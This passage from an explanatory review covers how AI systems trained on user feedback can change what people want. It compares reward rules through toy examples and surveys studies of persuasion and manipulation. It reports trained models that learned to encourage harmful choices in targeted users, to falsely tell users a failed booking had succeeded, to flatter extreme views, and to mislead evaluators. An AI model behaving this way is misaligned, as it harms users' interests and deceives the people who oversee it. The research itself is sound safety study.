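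Another objection is that premise 4 is true but too easy to satisfy. Normative ambiguity requires only one reachable evaluative state whose ranking of policies differs from the rest. If a system could brainwash Alice into wanting nothing but aniseed, her diet would be normatively ambiguous, even though nobody would doubt that we should trust the Alice who wasn't brainwashed. Ambiguity is therefore weak evidence of a real dilemma. Most of the dispute is about premise 5, because the brainwashed Alice's disagreement doesn't matter once we have a good reason to disregard her.

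### Is one standard the right one?

Some defenders of real-time reward would say the model needs no authoritative standard. If Bob really gets 100 from each exposure once he believes, converting him makes his life go better, and the total already includes his earlier horror as negative reward.

This defence assumes that we can add up scores over time and that a score of 100 means the same thing in both of Bob's conditions. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Even if the scores are comparable in principle, measuring them is difficult. The original Bob might object that he would have answered −1,000 if he had known that his one bad step would be weighed against years of contented belief. But if he may revise his score to get the result he wants, the believer may raise his too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that neither would ever have a reason to stop.

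They also describe a case in which real-time reward goes against every standard the person could hold. In her initial condition, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. Influencing her puts or keeps her in the second condition, and inaction returns her to the first. Inaction scores 5 higher by either standard, so the problem isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 in real time, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$.

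A defender of real-time reward can answer that the influenced person is happier, and that this matters more than her opinion of how she got there. That is a coherent view of welfare, but it means giving up the idea that the system is doing what she wants, because she never wants it to influence her. The case also shows that removing disagreement between standards would not be enough to make real-time reward safe.

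Other critics look for authority outside the person's actual conditions. They hold that each person has a true reward function, and that what she says on any given day is a distorted report of it. In one version, set out by the philosopher Roderick Firth in 1952, the right judgement is that of an ideal observer who knows everything and can vividly imagine all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI system should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

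Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but their main reply is that designers couldn't discover it. One way to try is to have a system infer it from what people say and do, which requires an accurate model of their mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both someone's preferences and her errors. For example, a man who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. The other way is to put the person in an ideal condition and ask her, but no real person can know everything.

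This reply leaves room for a more modest version of the idea, in which the designer consults a calm and well-informed Bob instead of an omniscient one. That would probably be enough in Bob's case. The method works whenever disagreement between a person's standards comes from ignorance, haste or pressure. It helps less with Alice if both of her later selves know the same facts about her health but weigh her health differently against an untroubled life. Further reflection might lead worried Alice and soothed Alice to agree, or it might make each of them more sure of her own view.

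*Constructive Alignment* instead gives authority to the person's standpoint at the end of the history. It objects that scoring by the preferences people express along the way privileges earlier or momentary standpoints, since people may come to regret what they wanted or affirm what once felt burdensome. One of its conditions is therefore that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged from her final evaluative state, stay low. This condition rightly takes regret into account, but the believing Bob has no regrets, so it would not protect him on its own.

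All of these proposals favour one standpoint, or one way of combining them, for reasons that come from outside the model, so they illustrate the argument's conclusion. This isn't necessarily a failing, because some choices are much better supported than others. Doctors, teachers and friends make such choices all the time without a complete theory, which Carroll and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But a developer who makes such a choice can't defend it by saying that the system merely gives people what they want.

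### When AI systems help to form the culture

When a system has influenced only one person, others can step in. Bob's sister can see what has happened to him because the system hasn't changed her standards. If AI systems influence a whole society, there may be nobody left whose standards they have not affected.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model would extend to this case if $\theta$ stood for the combined preferences of a group. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies this population version, including how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social ties and differences between people. It also identifies two ways current methods assume that values do not change. Developers may adopt a fixed set of values as the target, or a personalised assistant may aim at whatever it currently infers its user wants. Such a personalised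 assistant will follow changes in its user's preferences, including those it caused.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a larger process they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that a series of small advances in AI could reduce people's influence over the systems society depends on, including the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. Culture has so far depended on people to write stories, teach children and argue about rules, which has given them some control over how it develops. As AI systems take over more of this work, and also act as companions, mentors and debating partners, people lose some of that control, but the culture still shapes them.

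In a later essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, one of the same researchers argues that cultural evolution running on AI systems is an existential risk. He uses the large crosses on Alpine summits to show how much culture contributes to what people want. Biology may explain a taste for good food, but it's hard to see how it could explain a wish to carry a cross up a mountain. The title refers to a prophecy that led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in 1856 and 1857, after which tens of thousands starved. Such a destructive belief tends to die out with the people who hold it, but AI systems can repeat an idea without suffering its consequences, so one of the natural checks on harmful ideas could weaken.

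This can happen without any single optimiser planning it. In a hypothetical case, several companies test two versions of an assistant, one of which gently encourages people to consult it before every difficult decision. At first, users find this slightly intrusive and rate that version lower, but some companies keep it because people use it more. After a few years, people think it reckless to make a difficult decision without asking the assistant first. Users now rate the encouraging version higher, and the remaining companies adopt it. Each company followed its ratings or usage figures, and together they changed the norm users apply when they rate the assistant.

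*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast of permanent disempowerment, which could fail if progress stalled or people reacted in time. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about evaluation, because an assistant that enough people use can change a norm without becoming more capable.

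A shift in norms is also harder to measure than a change in one person. To find out what an assistant did to its users, researchers would normally compare them with people who don't use it, but those people pick up norms from users. Suppose 20 per cent of people thought it reckless to decide alone before the assistant appeared, and this would not have changed without it. If the figure rises to 60 per cent among users and 50 per cent among everyone else, the comparison will show an effect of 10 percentage points, although the assistant raised the figure among users by 40.

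## Evidence that AI systems change what their users want

A folk music fan who follows a recommender's suggestions for a year may end up preferring techno. But nobody can observe what she would have come to like without the recommender. Some researchers have avoided this problem by simulating users.

### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who repeatedly picked an item from a recommender's list. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all the users started with similar tastes. In line with Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, the users then shifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy.

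One recommender maximised only the value of the next item to the user. Another learned by trial and error to maximise the total value over many steps. Because the researchers knew every user's taste at every moment, they could value the same items by different standards. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated sessions:

| Standard used to value the items that users picked | Short-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender |
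|---|---|---|
| Their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The far-sighted recommender did about 31 per cent better when judged by users' tastes at the time. It drove those tastes into one small region, where users' choices were more predictable. The items they picked had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes.

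The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far. Its objective ignored everything after the next item, so it gained nothing from the tastes it left behind. Influence can therefore occur without being rewarded. It *occurs* when people end up with different wants from those they would otherwise have had. An objective *rewards* it when the change in people itself raises the system's score. (The influence incentives that Carroll and colleagues defined in 2024 are broader, because they include side effects.)

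High user ratings don't prove that an assistant has changed what its users want, because someone who has always enjoyed flattery will rate a flattering assistant highly.

The simulation shows that a far-sighted recommender will change people if it has an opportunity to gain by it. Carroll and colleagues built in that opportunity by making users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a recommender would gain by moving people towards those tastes. The simulation therefore can't show that real recommenders have such an opportunity, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that real settings may be different. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice.

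The 2022 study also tested a penalty for such shifts. Three of its four researchers then worked on the 2024 theory of influence incentives, and Carroll also helped test whether language models would learn similar behaviour.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the replies these users had rated highest and away from those rated lowest.

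The experiments used four settings. Within a few rounds, the model acting as a chatbot therapist had learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. It had also learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed where they could not see it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left the bad consequences out of its advice. When users asked political questions, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

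Real users are unlikely to all reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

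When another model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This comes closer to changing what users want, because a user who no longer wants to travel won't mind not having a ticket.

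These experiments are good evidence that user ratings can reward manipulation and that models can learn it in training. They are much weaker evidence of lasting changes in what people want, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the therapy model mainly learned which users would already reward encouragement. Where users' wishes did change, the change concerned a single decision.

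Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, because earlier theory suggested that longer horizons would make manipulation worse. They saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to their method, which was unstable at that length, so the result is only weak evidence for or against the theory.

The study had no real users. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues published a study with human evaluators, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead them about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This changes what the evaluators believe rather than what they want. In 2026, researchers mainly at Anthropic examined the ratings that real users give and what a model trained on human preferences rewards. Their results are less alarming than those of the simulations, but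 they don't rule out the same problem.

### Persuasion experiments

Recent experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change people's opinions and some of their choices. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

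The advantage seems to have come from how much information the systems could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 had also found that factual detail mattered more than personalisation or model size.

This makes it less likely that the conversations changed people's deeper preferences. Someone who gives money after learning what it will buy may be acting on a concern for children that she already had. In Russell's terms, she has updated her view of what to do. Her behaviour has changed, but a survey of her values might show no change.

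Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs and choices separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and for the other half it was instructed not to deceive.

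Participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then asked them to do something about their final view, first in principle and then with money from their bonus. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the people who read the cards:

| Topic | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often in both groups | More often in both groups | Signed a petition more often in both groups | No significant difference in donations |
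| Investment | More often in both groups, especially with manipulative tactics | More often in both groups | No significant difference in asking for an adviser | Invested more often in both groups |
| Health | Less often without manipulative instructions | More often with manipulative instructions | No significant difference in asking for an adviser | No significant difference in paying for a trial |

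The model changed people's stated views on all three topics, but four of the six comparisons of what people did showed no significant difference between the model and the cards.

The comparison is demanding because it measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided cards, which were themselves persuasive. The cards worked unusually well on health, where participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful.

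Manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, it used at least one such tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8 per cent when not, yet people in the two groups changed their views about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while casting doubt on people's surroundings and maligning outsiders were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

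Akbulut and colleagues measured all of this straight after the conversation and then told participants about the deception, so the results can't show whether any change would have lasted. The influence came from the model's instructions, and nothing in the experiment rewarded the model for changing anyone's mind.

### Conversations with a real assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied AI use outside the laboratory. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for three ways a conversation could make it harder for a user to live by her own values: distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with the assistant's, and leading her to act against her values.

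Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a fairly lenient test because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

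These figures describe what could happen to a user. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief:

| What happened to the user | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Acted against her own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Made a value judgement that was not her own | None detected | 0 |

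In the first group, some people came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In the second, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

That regret suggests that their values had not changed. A woman who wishes she had not sent a message still holds the standard by which she rejects it, so the assistant may have changed only what she did. The empty third row is harder to interpret, because the method depends largely on users recognising the harm within the same conversation, and someone whose standards had changed completely would feel no regret. The method is therefore least able to detect the kind of change that matters most for an objective based on people's judgements.

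The study can't establish how much of this Claude caused, because it had no comparison group of similar people who talked to someone else or to nobody. Users often asked for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they received, and people who already held unusual beliefs sought confirmation of them. In most of the groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on, which could be because the assistant influenced the user or because the user gradually revealed what she thought.

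A separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated covers a longer period, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that period and rose sharply around June 2025. The rise also appeared within high-risk subjects, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain it. The people who leave ratings may have changed, users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, and new models came out at about the same time. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

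### What ratings and preference models reward

The rated conversations also bear on whether user feedback rewards influence. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. Where users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, approval was again above average. Where they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that was not their own, it was well below. (So this sample did contain some cases of the kind that was missing from the December one.)

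Users who notice the harm rate the assistant lower, while those who come to believe something false are pleased with it. This would worry a developer who trained directly on ratings. But each user rated a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful assistant. Some users may also have wanted agreement from the start, in which case training on their ratings would reward flattery even though the assistant hadn't changed what they wanted.

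Developers who use human feedback usually train the assistant on a preference model rather than on the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of them. The share of selected answers that made users' judgements for them neither rose nor fell substantially as the sets grew. It should have risen if the preference model tended to score such answers higher.

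This null result counts against a simple reading of Williams and colleagues' simulations. A preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not strongly encourage harmful influence, as raw ratings might have done, but it did not discourage it either. The test covered only single answers, so it could not detect the kind of delayed reward the simulated recommender gained from, which arrives only after a user has changed and become easier to please.

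### What the evidence lacks

*Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. Most of the evidence concerns passing wants, or beliefs and single decisions that may not reflect a preference at all. A person who switches her imaginary savings to a riskier fund has not necessarily become more fond of risk. Researchers could find out by giving her an unrelated choice a few months later, with no chatbot present. Bowles proposed much the same test for institutions.

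Few studies follow people's values over long periods. Most measure opinions or single choices within days or weeks, and some within minutes. A short study can miss slow changes and overstate the importance of brief ones, since someone persuaded by a conversation may return to her old opinion a few days later.

Another weakness of thumbs-up ratings is that they measure how much people like an answer, not how strongly they want to come back. These can differ, as when someone checks her phone constantly without enjoying it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before almost every decision and were distressed about message limits. Some treated it as a therapist or a romantic partner. Single conversations can't show whether Claude created that dependence or lonely people sought it out. Trials that randomly assign people to companion chatbots and repeatedly measure both enjoyment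 and craving are better suited to the question. Randomly assigning people to a flattering or a candid assistant would similarly separate the effects of flattery from the tastes of people who seek it.

Averages can also hide influence on a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant moves 2 per cent of its users by 30 points on a 100-point scale and does not affect the rest. The average moves by 0.6 points. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. A study that finds no average effect therefore has not ruled out serious effects on a few people, such as the 2 per cent of users that Williams and colleagues' model targeted.

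Even a large, lasting change would not prove that an objective had rewarded it. In the simulation, researchers could value the same items by old and new tastes. With real people, they could approximate this by having new users of an assistant rate a set of answers, then rate the same answers again six months later, alongside a control group who had not used it. If only the users' ratings rose, the assistant would have led them to approve more of the same answers. To show that training had rewarded this, the researchers would also need to know whether those ratings were used to train the assistant, which usually only its developer knows.

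## Eight rules for choosing which preferences count

A developer who could measure exactly how an assistant changes people would still have to choose which of those people's judgements to train it on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice. They assume full knowledge of people's scores, so any remaining problem comes from the rule itself.

### The rules

Let $R_\theta^t$ stand for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the score that a person in evaluative state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. Most of the rules add up these scores over $H$ steps and differ in which $\theta$ they use.

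*Real-time reward* uses the standard the person holds at each moment:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}^t\Big]$$

This rule is based on the idea that whoever lives through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to this rule, as does TAMER, a method in which a person trains a robot by reacting to its behaviour as it happens.

*Myopic reward* uses the same standard but counts reward only one step ahead, so at each $t$ the system maximises $\mathbb{E}[R_{\theta_t}^t]$. The system therefore has no incentive to change what people will want later. Most deployed recommenders choose items this way. Chatbots trained on human feedback do too, if we count each reply as a step, because training usually rewards only the next reply.

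*Final reward* scores every step by the standard the person ends up with:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}^t\Big]$$

People often understand an experience better once it is over, which is the case for judging it in retrospect. A developer who asks for one rating at the end of a conversation comes close to following this rule. Training on human feedback also fits the rule if we count each word as a step, because the annotator judges the whole answer by the opinion she formed while reading it. Flattery and a confident tone can therefore sway her before she rates the answer.

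*Initial reward* replaces $\theta_H$ with $\theta_0$, the standard the person starts with. It looks safe because later changes of mind cannot affect the score. A developer approximates this rule by learning a model of what someone wants and then training a system against that model over long simulated conversations.

*Privileged reward* uses a single standard $\theta^*$ that the designer considers correct, whether or not the person ever holds it. Examples include Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, and methods that try to correct for people's biases.

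*Natural-shifts reward* allows for the fact that people change anyway. It weights each standard by the probability that the person would have held it at that time without the system:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta^t\Big]$$

If Alice had a 30 per cent chance of losing her health worries by March without any help, soothed Alice's standard gets 30 per cent of the weight in March. The 2022 recommender simulation did much the same, valuing items by the tastes users would have developed without the recommender.

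*Constrained real-time reward*, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, maximises real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

They also propose *ParetoUD*, which permits influence when every standard approves of it. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

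$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

The system then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better by one standard and at least as good by all the rest. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would rather walk away. One advantage is that nobody has to compare one Alice's scores with another's.

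The rules match training practices only loosely, as the double listing of human feedback suggests. Carroll and colleagues derive the matches by assuming that a system can tell a person's evaluative state from what it observes, and that different people change in the same ways. In practice, annotators often rate conversations that other people had, and developers pool the ratings. The resulting model is closer to a privileged reward, based on a standard that perhaps nobody holds.

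### Bob's case under each rule

In the table below, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The two columns of totals assume he starts with his original outlook. Each total covers three steps, except under myopic reward, where it covers only the first. The last column gives the best policy if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts.

| Rule | Always leave him alone | Always show him the content | Best policy | Best policy if he already believes |
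|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Show | Show |
| Myopic | 10 | −100 | Leave alone | Show |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Show | Show |
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Leave alone | Show |
| Privileged (original outlook) | 30 | −300 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Privileged (believer) | −300 | 300 | Show | Show |
| Natural shifts | 30 | −300 | Leave alone | Show once, then leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | 30 | Not allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
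| ParetoUD | Passes | Fails | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Final reward is the most dangerous rule for Bob because his original preferences don't count once he is converted. Converting him through exposure scores higher than inaction after only one step (100 versus 10), compared with three steps under real-time reward.

Under ParetoUD, each exposure lowers the original Bob's total by 110, so no policy that includes one can pass.

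The myopic reward and initial reward rules protect Bob only if the system starts interacting with him before he becomes a believer. If it starts later, they keep him a believer. The scores are the same for Diana on her sofa, so every rule that protects the original Bob also leaves her without a nudge to exercise.

### The poet who dislikes poetry

Initial reward does not remove the system's incentive to change a person's standards, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A designer who looked only at the original Bob's results might choose it because it ignores whatever the system does to the person's later standards.

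Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he takes up the life of a poet, he will find he is averse to it.

Suppose ambitious Derek values a step spent as a poet at 10, disenchanted Derek values it at −10, and both value any other step at 0. (The −10 comes from Carroll and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.) If the assistant encourages Derek, he spends the next step as a poet and dislikes it. If it stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns.

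Over three steps, constant encouragement earns $0 + 10 + 10 = 20$ under initial reward, while leaving Derek alone earns 0. The assistant will therefore make him a poet and keep him writing poetry. Those three steps are worth $0 - 10 - 10 = -20$ by the standards he holds at each step, and every further step subtracts another 10.

The assistant changes Derek because, while he is ambitious, he wants a life that he can't have without becoming disenchanted. It gains nothing from his dislike of poetry itself. Natural-shifts reward also leads to this change, since he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, and so does privileged reward if the designer picks his ambition as the correct standard.

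Final reward judges the whole history by the preferences Derek holds at the end. If the assistant encourages him throughout, he ends up disenchanted and scores the history at −20. But if it encourages him for two steps and stops on the last, his ambition returns and he scores his two steps as a poet at 20. Carroll and colleagues list this pattern as optimal under final reward, even though the assistant has made Derek live a life he disliked and then restored the one standard by which it was a success.

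Someone who values achievement over happiness could defend the assistant, because Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. That is a good reason to help him start, but a weaker reason to keep him at it once he has lost the ambition. Initial reward does not depend on whether he still has it.

### Lock-in

Initial reward can also trap people in the preferences they start with. If Bob is a believer when the developer learns what he wants, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he recovers by chance, the system will convert him again, even though he now objects, because it still uses the standard he held as a believer.

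Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting "value lock-in", other writers' term for the entrenchment of a whole society's values. Reward lock-in can happen to one person using one product. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

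The system can even prevent the experience that would have changed someone's mind. In a version of the cooperative video game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup, which takes three onions and one plate per dish. Doing a task makes the person like it more. Suppose she initially enjoys only delivering plates. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise their score, because she might come to enjoy delivering onions and deliver fewer plates. Under real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until she switches to onions, because she could then enjoy three deliveries per dish instead of one.

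Lock-in would matter even in cases less dramatic than a conspiracy theory. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and their peers' approval, while older people give more to emotionally meaningful relationships. An assistant would serve a woman of forty badly if it still used the standards she had at sixteen. *Moral Change or Noise?* adds that failing to follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences is bound to reduce their trust in a system.

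Asking again from time to time and retraining is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the person objects when the developer asks. Suppose Bob has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of recovering on his own at each step, and the system reconverts him at the next. A developer who asks at a random moment will then find a believer who wants more of the same 99 times out of 100. Retraining would help Derek more. Once disenchanted, he would say that he disliked poetry, and the updated assistant would let him stop. But his ambition would then return, and a later update might start the cycle again.

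The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds a common intuition in recent work that alignment should keep responding to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of relying on a static snapshot of preferences. This helps with changes the system didn't cause, but a system that follows every change also follows the ones it did cause, which is the same problem as with real-time reward.

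### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. For Alice's assistant, inaction could mean staying silent, but a news feed has to show its readers something. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared the algorithms with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and having no platform at all. They disagree about which baseline is right.

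The choice can decide the result. Take the reader who scores a clickbait headline at 5 and an honest one at 3 while she trusts the feed, and at 0 and 1 once it has disillusioned her. Over three headlines, her two standards give these totals:

| Standard | Three honest headlines | Three clickbait headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 9 | 15 |
| Disillusioned reader | 3 | 0 |

In this example, ParetoUD selects whatever the designer counts as inaction. If that is honest news, clickbait fails the test because the disillusioned reader would be worse off. If the feed already serves clickbait and that counts as inaction, honest news fails because the trusting reader would be worse off. Mixing the two doesn't help, since any departure from either baseline lowers one of the totals. Carroll and colleagues count honest news as inaction in their version of the example because a feed based on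 upvotes would show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The starting point of the comparison matters too. In the table of Bob's results, a system using natural-shifts reward shows a believing Bob the content only once more, because he would have recovered by then if left alone. But many systems replan at every step. If such a system starts from Bob's current condition each time it recalculates what he would be like without it, it will always start from a believer and never stop showing him the content.

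*Constructive Alignment* objects, more fundamentally, that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. Carroll and colleagues had already granted in 2024 that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but they consider it useful for theoretical analysis. They advise developers to be especially cautious about influence where that policy is hard to define. This is sensible advice about whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't give those three rules a baseline.

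### When every standard must agree

ParetoUD sometimes allows a system to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching, but both would agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the rule permits encouraging either career. It doesn't determine which one, and a designer who wanted to divide the gains fairly between the possible Taylors might still have to compare their scores.

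Unanimity can also miss a harm. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. He originally scores a one-unit day at −1 and a two-unit day at 0, but once he is anxious he scores a two-unit day at −5. ParetoUD still recommends frightening him. It compares policies by one standard at a time, and two units score higher than one by either standard, so it never compares the anxious man's −5 with the −1 he would have given if left alone.

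The gap arises because $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ doesn't take the person's next evaluative state as an input. The man can object to the assistant's action, but he can't directly score becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one standard to another, so that people could express meta-preferences about how they want to change.

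More often, though, the rule forbids too much. A policy fails if the person would reject it in any evaluative state they could reach, even one that only brainwashing would produce. This can make the test harder to pass as systems improve, because a more capable system can bring about more states in which the person might object, although it also has more policies to offer.

Constrained real-time reward is stricter still. Evaluative states include beliefs, so Alice's assistant breaks the constraint if it tells her that her blood test was clear and this changes how she judges her dinner, unless she would have heard the news at the same time anyway. Taken literally, the rule would prevent a tutor from teaching anything that changes how a student judges things.

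### How strong the case against the rules is

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence for the risk of influence is much stronger than their evidence for excessive caution. One example is enough to refute the claim that a rule never rewards harmful influence. The Bob and Derek examples together do this for real-time, final, initial and natural-shifts reward, and the clickbait example does it for myopic reward. Privileged reward depends on the designer's choice of standard, and the Derek example shows that even a sympathetic choice can go wrong. But the examples are toy models with one or two relevant choices, so they can't show how often a real system would run into such cases.

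Carroll and colleagues mark the best policy for each rule as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess in five examples, and they invite readers to disagree. Constrained real-time reward gets a favourable or roughly favourable mark in all five, as does ParetoUD in all but the water example, which they find hard to assess. The charge that these rules are too cautious rests instead on the argument that tutoring and therapy are worth having largely because they change people. That seems right for tutors and therapists, but the rules would give up much less in a product such as a spellchecker, which has few useful ways to change what people want.

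The failure of these eight rules also doesn't prove that every rule must fail, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". A designer could easily avoid some of the failures with a ninth rule, such as maximising initial reward but forbidding any policy with a lower real-time total than inaction. This rule would leave the original Bob alone. It would also stop the assistant from making Derek a poet, because his real-time total would be −20 instead of 0. But a Bob who already believes would stay locked in, since showing him the content scores highest by his initial standard and also raises his real-time total. Diana would stay on the sofa, because any rule that uses only the model's numbers must treat her as it treats the original Bob.

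*Constructive Alignment* instead places several conditions on how a person's values develop. For example, the values should remain coherent, the person should endorse them on reflection, and the system's influence should stay within bounds. Several conditions have an advantage over any single rule because one can catch what another misses. A check for regret at the end would protect a disenchanted Derek but not a contented believer, whom a limit on influence could protect. Somebody still has to decide how much influence is too much, and a limit strict enough for a news feed would probably make a tutor useless.

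## Welfare for people whose preferences adapt

All eight rules score a life by how somebody judges it, though they differ in whose judgement they use and when. A theory of welfare might do better if it could explain why some judgements are poor evidence of how well a life is going. Philosophers and economists have debated this mainly by considering people who have adjusted their wants to hardship.

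### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the story to argue against utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. By their measure, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive*.

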